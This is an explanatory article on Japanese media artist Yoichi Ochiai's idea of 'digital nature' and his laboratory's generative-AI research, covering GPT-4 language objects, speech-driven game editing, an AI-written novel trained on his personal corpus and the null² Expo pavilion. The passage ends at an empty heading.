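# Yoichi Ochiai on generative AI since ChatGPT

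## Who Yoichi Ochiai is and what "digital nature" meant before ChatGPT

Yoichi Ochiai, born in 1987, is a Japanese media artist, computer scientist and entrepreneur. He is a professor at the University of Tsukuba and comments on technology for a wide audience in Japan. Since November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, much of his commentary has been about generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or code after learning patterns from large collections of examples. He had already been arguing since 2015 that computation was spreading so widely that people would stop separating the digital from the natural, a condition he named "digital nature".

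### Career and public roles

Ochiai took a doctorate at the University of Tokyo in 2015 and joined the Tsukuba faculty the same year. According to the University of Tsukuba's *落合 陽一*, a staff record from September 2026, he has directed the university's Research and Development Center for Digital Nature since June 2020. He is also chairman of Pixie Dust Technologies, the company he founded in 2015 to make products from the computer control of sound and light. (The World Economic Forum's *Yoichi Ochiai* gives the title as chief executive.)

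In December 2017 Ochiai resigned as assistant professor at his university and returned as an associate professor heading a new research platform. He raised money from companies, and his own firm paid his salary. Tanabe (2019), in *ＡＩ、ＩｏＴ時代の雇用大ミスマッチにどう対応するか* ("How to respond to the great job mismatch of the AI and IoT age"), quotes Ochiai as explaining that this scheme allowed the laboratory to pay its students, whereas students at national universities often worked on company projects for nothing.

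Ochiai has held solo exhibitions of his art in Japan and abroad, and in 2016 he received an honorary mention at the Prix Ars Electronica, an Austrian prize for electronic art. Since 2017 he has hosted *Weekly Ochiai*, a discussion programme on the business news service NewsPicks that has run to more than 300 episodes. He took on government work soon after. *Yoichi Ochiai*, the biography on his website, lists a Cabinet Office panel on intellectual property strategy from 2018, the visionary council for Moonshot (a state programme that funds ambitious long-range research), and producing a theme pavilion for Expo 2025 in Osaka. His older profile, from about 2019, also lists a health ministry working group on innovation and a panel on the future of Tokyo.

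These posts explain why people listen to Ochiai on AI, but most of his own research before 2022 dealt with waves, displays and touch. As a rough measure, the University of Tsukuba's record lists 66.3 million yen in grants from 2019 for a project combining waves with digital fabrication, and 6.24 million yen between 2018 and 2021 for one on creative cooperation between human and machine intelligence.

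### From floating particles to a view of nature

Ochiai's concept of digital nature grew out of his doctoral work, in which he used ultrasound to hold small particles in the air and move them under computer control to form a picture. The result was both an image drawn by a program and a physical object made of particles. In *A Fulfilling Life in Harmony with Digital Nature*, an August 2025 interview from the Tsukuba Institute for Advanced Research, Ochiai explains that he reached the larger concept by abstracting from the aim of making things that are both image and matter.

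Ochiai chose "digital nature" as the name for his laboratory when he arrived at Tsukuba. He also used the phrase as the title of the last chapter of his 2015 book *The Age of Magic*. There he called the twentieth century the century of the image, dominated by mass media, and the present one the century of magic, because people now live among devices whose workings they cannot see.

Ochiai (2017), in *ユビキタスからディジタルネイチャーへ* ("From ubiquitous to digital nature"), a column for the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, gave an early, compact definition of digital nature as the stage after ubiquitous computing, the American computer scientist Mark Weiser's vision of computers all around us. Weiser had hoped for "calm technology" that would stay in the background. Ochiai expected a more drastic change, to a world where nobody could tell the virtual from the material or a human from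 a machine, and where a hybrid of people and machines would replace human-centred thinking. His remark that people were close to being unable to tell whether they were talking to a person or a program needed less reinterpretation after ChatGPT appeared than anything else he wrote about digital nature before 2022.

### The 2018 book

Ochiai set out the idea in full in June 2018 in *Digital Nature*, a long and deliberately odd book that opens like a novel and moves through history, philosophy and engineering. In its short definition, as Tanabe quotes it, highly developed computers will first become ubiquitous in society, then fuse with nature and cover the earth as a new ecosystem. The longer definition is more philosophical, as Ochiai wanted to get past the paired opposites he believed modern thought rests on, including analogue and digital, subject and object, and language and phenomenon.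 He said that this vision had not yet been realised, but that early signs of it were visible everywhere.

The book's plainest example is a digital projector. If it could reproduce every ray of light in a room as finely as the human eye can sample it, a person standing there could not tell by sight which parts of the scene were projected. Ochiai's argument requires only that human senses fail to detect the difference, not that a projected tree be a tree. This leaves open whether the result should be called "nature", and Tanabe, otherwise an admiring reader, found it strange to speak of inorganic machines as part of an ecosystem.

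The University of Tsukuba's leaflet about the centre, *デジタルネイチャー開発研究センター* (2021), describes using computer-controlled sound and light to float lifelike images, such as butterflies, in mid-air. It also describes a loop in which computers make artificial things, those things interact with the natural surroundings, sensors turn the outcome into data, and the data shape the next artificial things. This loop is the closest the concept comes to a mechanism that a laboratory can build and test.

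In the 2018 book, Ochiai argued that language compresses experience and forces it into frames, and that modern ideas could not change until people found a way around language. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples with a structure loosely modelled on nerve cells, seemed to offer one because they could convert images or sounds into other images or sounds by statistics alone, with no words in between.

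Ochiai argued that modern education made people uniform because factories needed interchangeable workers. He thought AI removed the need for uniformity, because a computer with a statistical model of the standard case can calculate how each person differs and fit people together despite their differences, like stacking apples and bananas without boxing them first. He expected machines to take over uniform tasks and people to find value in problems that are hard to standardise. Because knowledge would quickly lose its market value, workers would have to keep learning and hold several specialisms at once.

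Society would then divide into two ways of living. Ochiai called one "AI+BI", after basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. These people would do short, simple jobs under a machine's direction and share in the wealth that automation produced. He called the other "AI+VC", after venture capital. Its members would use machines to work with very few staff, take risks and supply the innovations that kept the system going. Tanabe objected that the division was too simple and doubted that it dealt directly with inequality or the needs of old people. The objection is strong for a country as aged as Japan, since the scheme as Tanabe describes it does not explain how anyone would move from the first group to the second.

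Ochiai was more careful than many about unemployment. The best-known estimate of the time, by Michael Osborne at Oxford, put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years. Later researchers who split each job into tasks put the figure at 9 percent. Ochiai instead claimed that established experts would lose work to the engineers who build AI, rather than to AI itself, as computer scientists moved into one field after another.

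### What a language model does

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a generative AI system that learns to continue text. *AIはどうして急に賢くなったのか、これからどうなるのか* ("Why did AI suddenly get clever, and what happens next?"; Kurohashi, 2024), a set of slides by the head of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, illustrates the training with a sentence about Japan's falling birth rate. The model predicts the next word from the opening words, then the one after that. The real sentence supplies the right answer each time, so nobody has to label the data by hand. Each error is used to slightly adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. After training, a user can type a question about the birth rate, and the model continues the text one word or piece of a word at a time.

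The typed question is a prompt. It changes only the text that the model continues, not the parameters, so a new conversation starts from the same model. Additional training adjusts the parameters again, using data that someone has chosen, and the change remains whatever a user types later. Asking a model to write in Ochiai's style is prompting. The novel discussed later came from a model that had additional training on roughly 350 million characters of Ochiai's own writing and speech.

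Two of the 2018 arguments look different after ChatGPT. Ochiai had looked to neural networks for a way around language, but ChatGPT, which brought AI to the general public, learned from text and takes its instructions in words. Within months of its release, he returned to language himself in an April 2023 paper on "language objects". The forecast about experts also needs amending, because a lawyer who can prompt a general model in ordinary Japanese does not have to wait for a computer scientist to enter the law. The forecast better fits the work of training a model further and building dependable tools around it, since both have required engineering skill.

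### The idea after ChatGPT

In *SINIC理論とデジタルネイチャー* ("SINIC Theory and Digital Nature"), an article in the journal of Japan's Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers, Ochiai (2024) compared digital nature with a much older forecast. OMRON's *SINIC Theory* credits that forecast to Kazuma Tateishi, founder of the electronics maker Omron, who presented it with collaborators at a futures research conference in 1970. Tateishi's premise was that new science leads to new technology, which changes society, and society's needs then prompt further technology and science.

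Tateishi drew a sequence of societies from this. In OMRON's *経営の羅針盤 サイニック（SINIC）理論* ("A compass for management"), the information society begins in 1974, an "optimisation society" in 2005 and an "autonomous society" in 2025. The chart also includes a "natural society". This plainly appeals to a theorist of digital nature, because here too the machine age leads towards something called nature. But it is weak support for Ochiai's idea. A 1970 chart that puts an "autonomous society" in 2025 looks prescient in a period of AI agents, but the label is vague enough to fit many different futures.

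Ochiai's later texts apply the scheme directly to language models. In *万博を終えて* ("After the Expo"), an essay he finished in December 2025, Ochiai (2026) returns to the argument of *The Age of Magic*. He argues that people today use smartphones and LLMs as early humans used fire, getting results without understanding the principles, and so live in a world of magic again. He now considers immediacy the essence of magic, and says an LLM makes expert knowledge available at once, as if time and distance had folded up. He also sees the line between maker and user fading, as between author and reader, composer and DJ, and a paper's writer and its reviewer.

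Ochiai is more specific about the change in human work in his 2025 interview with the Tsukuba Institute for Advanced Research. His diagram shows society moving from people making things together with machines to AI-equipped machines carrying out designs by themselves, while people choose among the results. This goes beyond the 2018 account, at least for the "AI+VC" group, whose members were supposed to do the inventing.

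In the same interview, he makes his most factual argument that digital nature has already arrived. He cites research showing that the mass of human-made objects overtook the mass of all living things around 2020, and says that "most artificial objects are embedded with computers". A published study supports the first claim, but none supports the second, which does not follow from the first because most human-made mass is concrete, gravel, brick and asphalt.

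The definition of digital nature has barely changed. In *null²*, a paper on his Expo pavilion, Ochiai (2025) still describes computing that merges into the natural environment and "a new vision of nature beyond anthropocentrism". The concept covered floating particles in 2015 and language models a decade later with little alteration, which makes it hard for any new technology to contradict. Evidence can count against the narrower claims about language, experts and the division of work.

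### Timeline, November 2022 to late 2026

The University of Tsukuba record supplies the dates of the co-written papers.

- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **April 2023:** Ochiai's paper on language objects appears.
- **March 2024:** The article on SINIC theory and digital nature appears.
- **December 2024:** Ochiai and two colleagues present a paper on AI-generated ambrotypes, a nineteenth-century type of photograph on glass.
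- **April 2025:** null², the pavilion where visitors meet digital avatars of themselves, opens at Expo 2025 in Osaka.
- **September 2025:** Ochiai's paper documenting null² appears.
- **13 October 2025:** null² closes with a farewell ceremony.
- **November 2025:** Ochiai and colleagues release a paper on what people learn about themselves from debates between digital humans.
- **August 2026:** A co-written paper on language models and culture shock appears in the *Journal of International Students*.
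- **By late 2026:** The novel is out, the work of a model with additional training on Ochiai's personal corpus.

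## Research papers: language models as a way to program the world

In *Towards Digital Nature*, an April 2023 paper on language objects, Ochiai, Kondo and Fushimi (2023) tried to turn digital nature into a programming method. They proposed using GPT-4, which OpenAI had released only weeks earlier, to translate everyday words for things into working program code. Ochiai is the first-named author, so the paper's claims are his own in a way that those in the laboratory's later papers are not. Maya Grace Torii, a doctoral student, led three of the later papers, and Ichiro Matsuda and Komichi Takezawa led another. Ochiai's name comes last on each of these, the usual place for the head of a laboratory.

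### Three kinds of object

A programmer who wants to simulate a cat and a robot vacuum cleaner normally writes a class for each. A class is a template that lists the data an object holds, such as its position and speed, and the functions it can carry out, such as jumping or turning. The programmer also has to write code for what happens when the cat meets the vacuum cleaner. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 45 with ten objects to 4,950 with a hundred. Ochiai and colleagues wanted a language model to work out what happens in each encounter from what it had learned about things like cats and vacuum cleaners.

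They use "linguistic object" to mean a thing as it is named and described in words, and they treat a dictionary as the collection of all such objects. A "Turing machine object" is a thing as it is defined in program code, such as a class in Python or Java. A cat defined in code can have a speed that a computer can use, which a dictionary's cat lacks, but it won't react to a vacuum cleaner unless the programmer has thought of that.

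An "abstract language object" links the two. It is a structured description in words, with parts, skills and states, which GPT-4 can either simulate in text or convert into code. The authors compare the step from prompts to abstract language objects with the step from older procedural languages such as C to object-oriented ones. The comparison somewhat overstates the change, because users still enter an abstract language object into GPT-4 as a prompt. It is better understood as a way of organising prompts than as an alternative to them.

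### The 12-step prompt

The method depends on a system prompt, a standing instruction that applies to the whole conversation. It has 12 numbered steps:

- **Steps 1 and 2** have GPT-4 define a main object and a list of its sub-objects. Each new object affects all the others.
- **Steps 3 to 6** add skills, knowledge and states to the sub-objects, along with a check of the starting state and a way to detect later states.
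- **Steps 7 to 9** create a "manager" object, which keeps track of the state and produces a list of next actions suited to the surroundings.
- **Steps 10 to 12** turn the result into a formatted script in which objects refer to one another by name, with changes of wording to prevent or correct errors.

Several steps end in "or Skip" or "or Reload", like commands in a program, but no separate software enforces them. GPT-4 processes them as ordinary text, so it might not carry out the check in step 5. Step 11 also calls for the script to work "as reinforcement learning", a method in which a system improves through trial and reward. From a prompt alone, GPT-4 can at most describe such learning or write code for it.

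### From prompt to 3D scene

For their main demonstration, Ochiai and colleagues adapted the system prompt so that GPT-4 wrote its objects in JavaScript, using Three.js, a library for 3D graphics in a web browser. They had GPT-4 create a cat, pack the cat's definitions into a single class and add a function to update the cat in every frame of the animation. They did the same for a physical world, then had GPT-4 redefine the cat from scratch to live in that world, and added a Roomba, a brand of robot vacuum cleaner. Finally, they had to request the encounter between the two as another object, "cat meets roomba", with its own update function, but they could do this with a sentence instead of writing the code themselves.

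The researchers did much of the work around the classes that GPT-4 generated. They wrote the main simulator, which had a ground and a sky but no physics engine, and connected each class to its animation loop. Every object was a cube of the same size, covered with a picture that the image generator DALL·E 2 made from the object's name. The researchers altered GPT-4's classes to accept these cubes. When the program failed, they either asked GPT-4 for a solution or corrected small mistakes by hand. When the generated code needed something more complex, they disabled that part and used some of the rest.

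The finished cat could jump and meow, and the Roomba could move, turn and escape from the cat. The printed prompts list none of these abilities, so GPT-4 supplied them from the words "cat" and "roomba". This demonstrates the central idea. But the paper gives no count of the errors or the authors' corrections, so it is unclear how much of the working scene GPT-4 produced.

The manual repairs date from early 2023. *Lottery and Sprint Arcade* (Torii, Murakami and Ochiai, 2026) describes GROMIT, a 2024 system that writes and compiles new game behaviour during play without a developer's help. It succeeded 85 percent of the time in a controlled test, though 4 to 5 percent of its attempts had unintended effects on the game. Coding agents now routinely run a program, read the error message and rewrite the code themselves.

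The other two cases in the 2023 paper produced only text and images. In the classroom case, GPT-4 filled in tables of details about a room, a student and a teacher, then simulated a lesson for 25 students. The details were also fed to the image generator Midjourney. In the printed prompts, the teacher is John Smith, who teaches mathematics, but the classroom and the lesson belong to Jane Doe, a science teacher. Ordinary object-oriented code avoids this kind of inconsistency by having the lesson refer to the teacher already defined.

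In the connected-devices example, GPT-4 simulated a smartphone connecting to a printer through a Wi-Fi router. It produced plenty of technical specifications but little about how the devices looked, so the pictures resembled diagrams. The prompt printed in the paper ends with a request for a teacher to teach 25 students, apparently left over from the classroom example.

### What the authors measured

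The 2023 paper measures only how much GPT-4's answers varied when it was given the same request 20 times. The researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and compared the lists in pairs by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. They repeated the test at different "temperatures", a setting that controls how random the answers are, and used 0.7 for the demonstrations.

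| Average similarity of answers | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Roomba: creating the objects | 0.978 | 0.973 | 0.804 |
| Cat and Roomba: having them meet | 0.922 | 0.909 | 0.834 |
| Classroom: creating the objects | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.837 |
| Classroom: having them interact | 0.895 | 0.900 | 0.861 |
| Devices: creating the objects | 0.980 | 0.953 | 0.837 |
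| Devices: having them connect | 0.920 | 0.898 | 0.847 |

At the 0.7 setting, GPT-4 described the objects consistently but was less consistent about their interactions, which were the reason for the method. The authors accept that, for now, users must check that an object has the properties it needs, but they also call the model's ability to improvise a sign of "robustness and versatility". The scores can't be used to judge that claim, because twenty copies of the same wrong answer would score a perfect 1, and the test used a simplified text task rather than the JavaScript programs.

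In their abstract, Ochiai and colleagues call the approach "groundbreaking" and look forward to objects and simulations that people can manipulate "effortlessly". They did not measure effort, speed or accuracy, or test the system with outside users. In discussing its limitations, they acknowledge that abstract language objects behave unpredictably because they lack domain knowledge, meaning the rules that govern the real things. As a result, the seamless interaction between digital and physical that Ochiai's idea requires "remains unattainable".

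The paper proposes to fix this by adding the missing rules to the objects. That is a minor task for a cube with a cat on it, but a power grid would require much of the expert work that the method was supposed to save. The paper also warns that attackers could tamper with digital models of such systems to cause physical harm.

### Players who edit games by speaking

Torii's work on games applies a similar idea, changing a program through ordinary language, but presents it to users. The first version, *Lottery and Sprint* (Torii, Murakami and Ochiai, 2023), dealt with board games. It used AutoGPT, an open-source program that has a GPT model divide a goal into tasks and work through them. AutoGPT surveyed existing games, then wrote, reviewed and revised rules.

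Twelve people tested the system in three teams. One member of each team, the game master, chose a game from three candidates and passed feedback to AutoGPT between rounds of play. The three game masters gave the system an average of 77.58 out of 100 for creativity support. Their median rating of the rules' fairness rose from 2 to 4 between rounds, but the players' median stayed at 3. AutoGPT produced contradictory rules, forbidden materials and boards with missing parts. One game master could not predict what difference each instruction would make.

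Reading new rules and playing a whole game after every change was slow, so for the July 2026 study, Torii and colleagues rebuilt an arcade cabinet running a game in the style of *Space Invaders*. A player presses a button and speaks a request such as "make it faster". Speech recognition turns the request into text, which is sent to an August 2024 version of GPT-4o along with the game's current settings. The model first lists the changes it proposes, with a reason and an expected effect for each, then converts them into edits to the settings file, such as raising the enemies' speed from 1.2 to 1.6. The game then restarts so the player can compare it with the previous version.

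The model can change about 100 settings, including those for enemies, bullets, appearance and sound. In the 2023 paper, GPT-4 invented the classes and people made them run. Here people wrote the game in advance, and the model only adjusts values within it. This narrower task helps explain why the system worked so dependably. Of 715 spoken commands, 694 (97.1 percent) produced a valid update, meaning that the settings file accepted the edit, whether or not the player got what they wanted. The system rejected the rest without changing the game.

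The 21 participants, aged 21 to 52, were recruited on a university campus. Each completed five trials, with at least two successful edits per trial. Most average ratings in the closing survey were near 4 out of 5, and participants reported a moderate workload.

Torii and colleagues found no reliable differences between experienced programmers, amateurs and people who had never programmed. They rightly warn that this does not prove the groups were equal, since each had only six to eight members. Average overall workload was 27.2 for the experienced programmers and 10.7 for those with no experience, but only a larger study could show whether that gap is real. The groups seemed to use the system differently. In their comments, 83.3 percent of the experienced programmers mentioned the written guide to the settings, compared with 28.6 percent of the non-programmers. People who used the guide were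 more likely to name specific settings, while others made requests such as "make it harder".

The abstract links changes to visible features, such as colours and bullets, with ease of use, and changes to the core of the game with enjoyment. The evidence is weaker than this wording suggests. The p-values were 0.095 for ease of use and 0.053 for enjoyment, both above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the results section describes both links only as trends.

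Participants' written comments give more detail about creativity. Some enjoyed not knowing what a command would do. Others had a goal, such as filling the screen with bullets, and one with no programming experience described the process as "creating my own new game". Two experienced programmers could not easily add mechanics that the settings did not include. The study had no comparison condition, so it cannot show whether speaking to a model is better than, say, moving sliders on a screen.

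### Research analysis and tactile pictures

The laboratory has also tried language models on research like its own. In *Expanding Horizons in HCI Research Through LLM-Driven Qualitative Analysis*, Torii, Murakami and Ochiai (2024) had GPT-4 interpret answers to open survey questions, which usually takes researchers many hours of sorting and labelling. They chose three published papers on human-computer interaction whose raw data were available. They gave GPT-4 the survey answers, a summary of the paper without its findings, and the paragraph before the passage it had to write. They had it write each of 32 passages five times and scored the results by similarity to the published text.

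Average scores for the passages ranged from 0.437 to 0.813. Many of the low scores came where the original reported participant counts or relied on a direct quotation, which is where readers most need the analysis to be exact. Torii and colleagues nevertheless claim in the abstract that language models "match the efficacy of traditional analysis methods". Their test cannot support this, because a passage can resemble the published one and still get the finding wrong, or be a sound reading of the same data without resembling it. They acknowledge that similarity may miss meaning and call for better benchmarks. Also, 27 of the 32 passages came from a single paper, and they did not check whether GPT-4 had seen the published papers in training.

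A smaller study of generative AI in creative work used a more convincing test. Digital Nature Group's *DNG in ASSETS* (2025) summarises research by Kengo Tanaka, Ayaka Tsutsui and Ochiai on raised pictures that blind readers explore by touch. Two blind experts, who had each supervised tactile picture books for more than 40 years, compared AI-assisted pictures with conventionally made ones. They rated some of the AI-assisted pictures as highly as the conventional ones, but found that others had lines that were too thin or overlapping shapes that were hard to tell apart. The result is tentative because the study used seven pictures and two judges. The researchers concluded that people must stay involved in the design.

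### Debates between digital humans

In *Knowing Ourselves Through Others*, Matsuda, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) asked what people learn by building a chatbot that argues for them. The study grew out of a summer-camp event on 6 August 2025, according to the project page, *Digital Human Debates* (2025). Nine school students in three teams spent six months preparing "digital humans", talking characters that ran on GPT-4o. They shaped the characters with prompts and documents the system could retrieve facts from, without additional training. Each team prepared eight characters, one for each side of four topics, including euthanasia and basic income. A roulette wheel set the topic and side just before each debate.

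The three teams took different approaches. One wrote a detailed character called Rio, who dismissed opponents' arguments as "cognitive shutdown". Another used historical figures such as Gandhi and had ChatGPT criticise the results. The third kept the supplied system prompt unchanged and loaded complete speeches, so its digital human mainly delivered the students' own arguments.

Several students said that watching the debates made them look at their own thinking. One experienced debater found recordings of herself embarrassing but could listen to the digital human objectively. Another student realised that he often spoke on impulse and began to check whether his statements were logical. Based on these interviews, Matsuda and colleagues propose "Reflecting with AI" as a new part of AI literacy, alongside understanding, using and judging the technology. They add that the effect depends on how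 far the digital human strays from its maker's intentions, because if it strays too far, the maker stops seeing any connection with it.

The test results provide little support for this. Within about a month of the contest, the nine participants and twelve other students took a 20-question test of generative AI literacy. Participants did significantly better on one question, about which tasks generative AI performs accurately. With 20 questions and a 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about one such difference. The students were not tested before the contest, and the test did not measure reflection, so the evidence for the new skill comes from interviews with the students.

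## Works made with AI: a novel and an Expo pavilion

For his first commercially published novel, Ochiai trained the model itself on his own words, whereas the students in the digital human debates shaped their characters with prompts and documents. Crossmedia Publishing released the novel, *Subete wa keisan de dekiteiru* ("Everything Is Made of Computation"), on 18 September 2026. In it, Shinichi Miwa, a 29-year-old systems engineer, talks with an AI that calls itself Negi, a title for a Shinto priest, about unfair treatment at work, jealousy, marriage, his parents and the death of someone important to him.

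Two days later, the Japanese culture site Real Sound published *1文字も書いていない？* (2026) ("Not one character written?"), an interview in which Ochiai explained how he made the book. He said that an LLM wrote every character of the text. This is his own account, and he has an obvious interest in the book being seen as written entirely by AI.

### From flat drafts to a trained model

Ochiai often wrote fiction as a student but had no time for it as an adult, and a series he wrote for the literary magazine *Bungakukai* turned into essays. He thought his prose was distinctive and had begun to wonder how it would work as literature when an editor proposed a novel.

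He told Real Sound that a novel can move forward on "texture" alone, meaning words that feel good to read whether or not they mean anything. He ranks music first in this respect, then poetry and haiku, then the novel. This fits his 2018 complaint that language forces experience into frames, since texture is the part of language that depends least on meaning. He said most of his work was building a dataset and developing a model whose prose had a pleasing texture.

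He began by designing a harness (the tools, rules and running environment that let a model carry out a long task) and a loop, which sets the order of the model's steps and how it repeats them. He had this system write the novel several times. The prose between the lines of dialogue was flat and unpleasant to read, and the drafts had little literary novelty.

Ochiai began giving a model additional training in February 2026. He said the early versions were no good, but the writing suddenly improved around July, and he rebuilt the harness to suit the new model. The book went on sale in mid-September, so he can have had little more than two months to produce the final text and have it edited and printed.

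Ochiai did not name the model he started his training from or give any measure of the improvement. The base model supplies much of what a novel needs, including grammar, general knowledge and common story patterns, so if he moved to a newer one between February and July, that alone could have improved the prose. The story may also have helped, because a novel built on conversations needs less narration, which was the weak point of the early drafts, and half of this one's dialogue belongs to an AI.

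### The personal corpus

A modest amount of data produced no individuality at all, Ochiai said. He ended up with about 350 million characters, which he compared to 4,000 paperbacks. That is small for an LLM's training data but very large for one person's writing. He gave these rounded figures for its parts:

| Material | Characters | Share of the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on X | 20 million | 5.7% |
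| Posts on note, a Japanese blogging platform | 25 million | 7.1% |
| The rest of his own writing | 255 million | 72.9% |
| Transcribed speech from interviews and conversations | 30 million | 8.6% |
| Unexplained difference | 20 million | 5.7% |

The 255 million figure comes from subtraction. Ochiai put all his own writing, including his posts on X and note, at about 300 million characters, or 86 percent of the set. The unexplained 20 million may just be rounding.

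The total for his own writing is harder to accept. The material goes back about 20 years, to the Mac he used at university, so 300 million characters comes to some 41,000 a day, or nearly half a paperback by his own comparison. The total is probably so high because the set contains more than he typed. Unless he filtered them out, it likely includes other people's messages and repeated quotations from his email and LINE (a messaging app) logs, and several drafts of the same text from his old computers.

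That possibility also raises a privacy question. LLMs sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and people who wrote to Ochiai years ago could not have expected their messages to be used in producing a novel.

Ochiai nevertheless considers the private material essential. He found that training a model on books alone gave only parody, although he said people often assume a few dozen books are enough to reproduce an author's voice. Published books tend to share one polished public style, so a model may learn the most noticeable mannerisms and repeat them. His roughly 250 academic papers follow a set form, and adding more of them brought out no individuality. The text improved sharply once he included personal writing and speech, such as old diaries from the social network mixi.

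This is plausible, but he changed the amount of data as well as the kind, and he says himself that the amount matters. A fair test would be to train two copies of the same base model, one on books and the other on the same amount of private messages, and ask readers to compare the results.

The interview's headline quotes Ochiai as saying that individuality does not come out unless a life has flavour. His experience with the novel supports a narrower claim, because the model learned from the records of his life. An equally rich life that left no diaries or messages would have given it nothing to learn from. Ochiai is unusually well documented, as he has posted online since his student days and hosts a regular discussion programme.

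### Who is the author?

Ochiai left all revision after the first draft to AI. He strictly avoided changing the text himself or telling the AI to fix a particular passage, because direct correction by a person would have made the title untrue. He did not write the afterword either.

AI also made the cover. Ordinary image generation gave too little sense of detail, so Ochiai had the AI work in stages. It generated motifs and converted them into material data, which control how a surface looks and how light falls on it. It then combined these in Unreal Engine, a program for making games and 3D graphics, and lit the scene.

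Even if he didn't write a single character of the text, he could still have had a great deal of control. He accepted the commission, selected the training data and designed the harness and the loop. He decided which versions of the model were good enough and rejected the early drafts, which is a way of editing the whole book at once. He also chose the method for the cover and the rule against corrections. That rule still leaves a lot of room to change the text indirectly, because someone who dislikes a paragraph can add a general instruction to the harness against paragraphs of that kind and run the loop again.

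Clay Tech's *I Turned Generative AI Into My Writing Team* (2026), a blog post by a company manager, describes the kind of correction that Ochiai ruled out. The manager designed the plot, characters and setting, then used Anthropic's Claude to write and revise a novel of more than 300,000 characters in about 25 days. This took over 500 revision requests, roughly one for every 600 characters, and a complete rewrite when small fixes no longer helped. Vague requests failed, so the manager read the entire text and gave a reason with each instruction. The post calls this role "director" rather than "writer". Ochiai had less control over individual sentences than the manager did, but far more over the model that produced them.

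Ochiai has a claim to be the author because the model learned its style largely from his words, he built the process, and he took responsibility for the result by publishing it under his name. People commonly credit program-generated drawings to the artist who wrote the program, although the artist drew none of the lines. The book's marketing also relies on Ochiai, and one edition comes with a video interview with him.

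But a novelist ordinarily chooses the words and can answer for each of them, and Ochiai deliberately gave up that choice. The base model had also been trained on a vast amount of other people's writing. The style doesn't settle the matter either, because few people would call Ochiai the author if a stranger had trained a model on his posts and published a novel in his manner. His claim therefore depends on the design, the selection and the decision to publish, which make him more clearly the author of the project than of its sentences.

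Japanese readers already knew of a milder case, Rie Kudan's Akutagawa Prize-winning novel. Kudan estimated that about 5 percent of the book consisted of sentences copied directly from ChatGPT, according to Hayadan's *The writer who received an award for writing with artificial intelligence*. She could decide where each of those sentences went and whether to keep it, which Ochiai's rule prevented him from doing for any sentence in his book.

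### What readers can judge so far

By early December 2026, 11 weeks after the novel came out, there appeared to be no substantial independent review of it and no blind comparison, in which readers judge passages without knowing who or what wrote them. Ochiai is well placed to run one if he kept his earlier drafts. Readers who know his essays could compare passages from the harness-only drafts, the published novel and fiction he wrote himself as a student. If they could not tell the novel from his own fiction but easily picked out the early drafts, that would support his account of the training.

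Such a test would measure likeness to Ochiai, and a novel can imitate him faithfully without being good. Other writers have distinguished human from machine fiction more generally. BSS's *Murakami says his novels are 'different' from AI literature* (2026) reported Haruki Murakami's statement in July 2026 that he writes novels "completely different" from AI literature. He said this more than two months before Ochiai's book appeared, so he was not judging it.

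### null²: meeting an avatar in a hall of mirrors

Ochiai had already tried using AI to imitate people in 2025, on a larger scale and with much less data about each person. His pavilion at Expo 2025 in Osaka offered a digital double to visitors who installed two phone apps. The pavilion's name, null², combines the programming term for an empty value with the Buddhist idea of emptiness. The 2 refers to the two uses of "emptiness" in the Heart Sutra's line "form is emptiness, emptiness is form".

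In his paper on the pavilion, Ochiai describes a visit that began at home, with an email asking visitors to download the apps and create an avatar. The building was covered in flexible mirror film that bulged and rippled, distorting the reflections of the crowd and the surroundings. The theatre inside had mirrors and LED screens on its walls, floor and ceiling. The "monolith", a movable screen about two metres high, stood in the middle beneath mirrored cubes on robot arms.

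The theatre ran in two modes. In Installation Mode, visitors stood outside the mirrored room and watched artificial life forms move across the screens. In Dialogue Mode, they entered, and avatars appeared on the monolith during a prepared story that ran from the mastery of fire, through religion, tools and science, to a future of digital nature. Afterwards, visitors reached a timeline of human history and a tea room with a golden robot arm and 3D-printed tea bowls.

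Generative AI was responsible for only part of this:

| Part of null² | How it worked | Generative AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving façade | Robot arms, speakers and other devices pushed and shook the mirror film | No |
| Artificial life forms | Patterns grew from the mathematical rules of a system called Lenia, and sensors let visitors' positions alter them | No |
| Story in the theatre | The production team prepared it in advance | No |
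| Avatar's body | A phone scan supplied the visitor's shape and appearance | No |
| Avatar's voice | Software cloned the visitor's voice | Yes |
| Avatar's conversation | An LLM produced replies using a profile of the visitor | Yes |
| Images and sound around the avatar | The system generated them from the visitor's conversation and interests | Yes |

The life forms in null² come from Lenia, which resembles a simulation of cells in which each point on a grid changes according to the points around it. Repeating this calculation produces lifelike creatures that the program has not learned from examples. Although this is the part of null² most easily mistaken for generative AI, it is closer to Ochiai's older work with computed physical effects than to ChatGPT.

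### How the avatars worked

To make an avatar, a visitor first scanned their whole body with Scaniverse, an app that uses Gaussian splatting. This technique represents a person as a cloud of soft-edged coloured blobs, which a computer can quickly redraw from any angle. The second app, Mirrored Body, cloned the visitor's voice and chatted with them by speech or text. It built a profile from these conversations, which the LLM used to generate the avatar's replies. The app moved the avatar's face and lips in time with the speech. Users could also talk to other visitors' avatars.

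At the pavilion, the avatar data on visitors' phones synchronised with the theatre. In each Dialogue Mode session, the system picked three visitors at random and put their avatars on the monolith, with their own voices and personal information. Everyone else watched, so the experience was less personal than in Ochiai's general description, in which "visitors" converse with their digital counterparts, though people could still talk to their avatars at home.

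Ochiai connects the app to the Buddhist denial of a fixed self. He hopes that a person who meets a digital copy will see the self as fluid. The profile does change as conversations add to it, but the app also fixes a version of someone by storing their face, voice and preferences, and others can meet that version when the person isn't there.

He writes that blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter secretly, protects the avatar data from unauthorised changes and misuse. It can help against unauthorised changes, but it does little to stop someone with legitimate access from misusing a voice or a face. Preventing that requires access rules and limits on what the company keeps.

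Ochiai has also suggested a use beyond art, in which emergency workers might one day question the digital double of an unconscious patient. A convincing imitation would be dangerous here, because an LLM can fill a gap in the medical record with a plausible guess. The workers would need the record itself, and should use the double at most to search it.

### Visitors and reception

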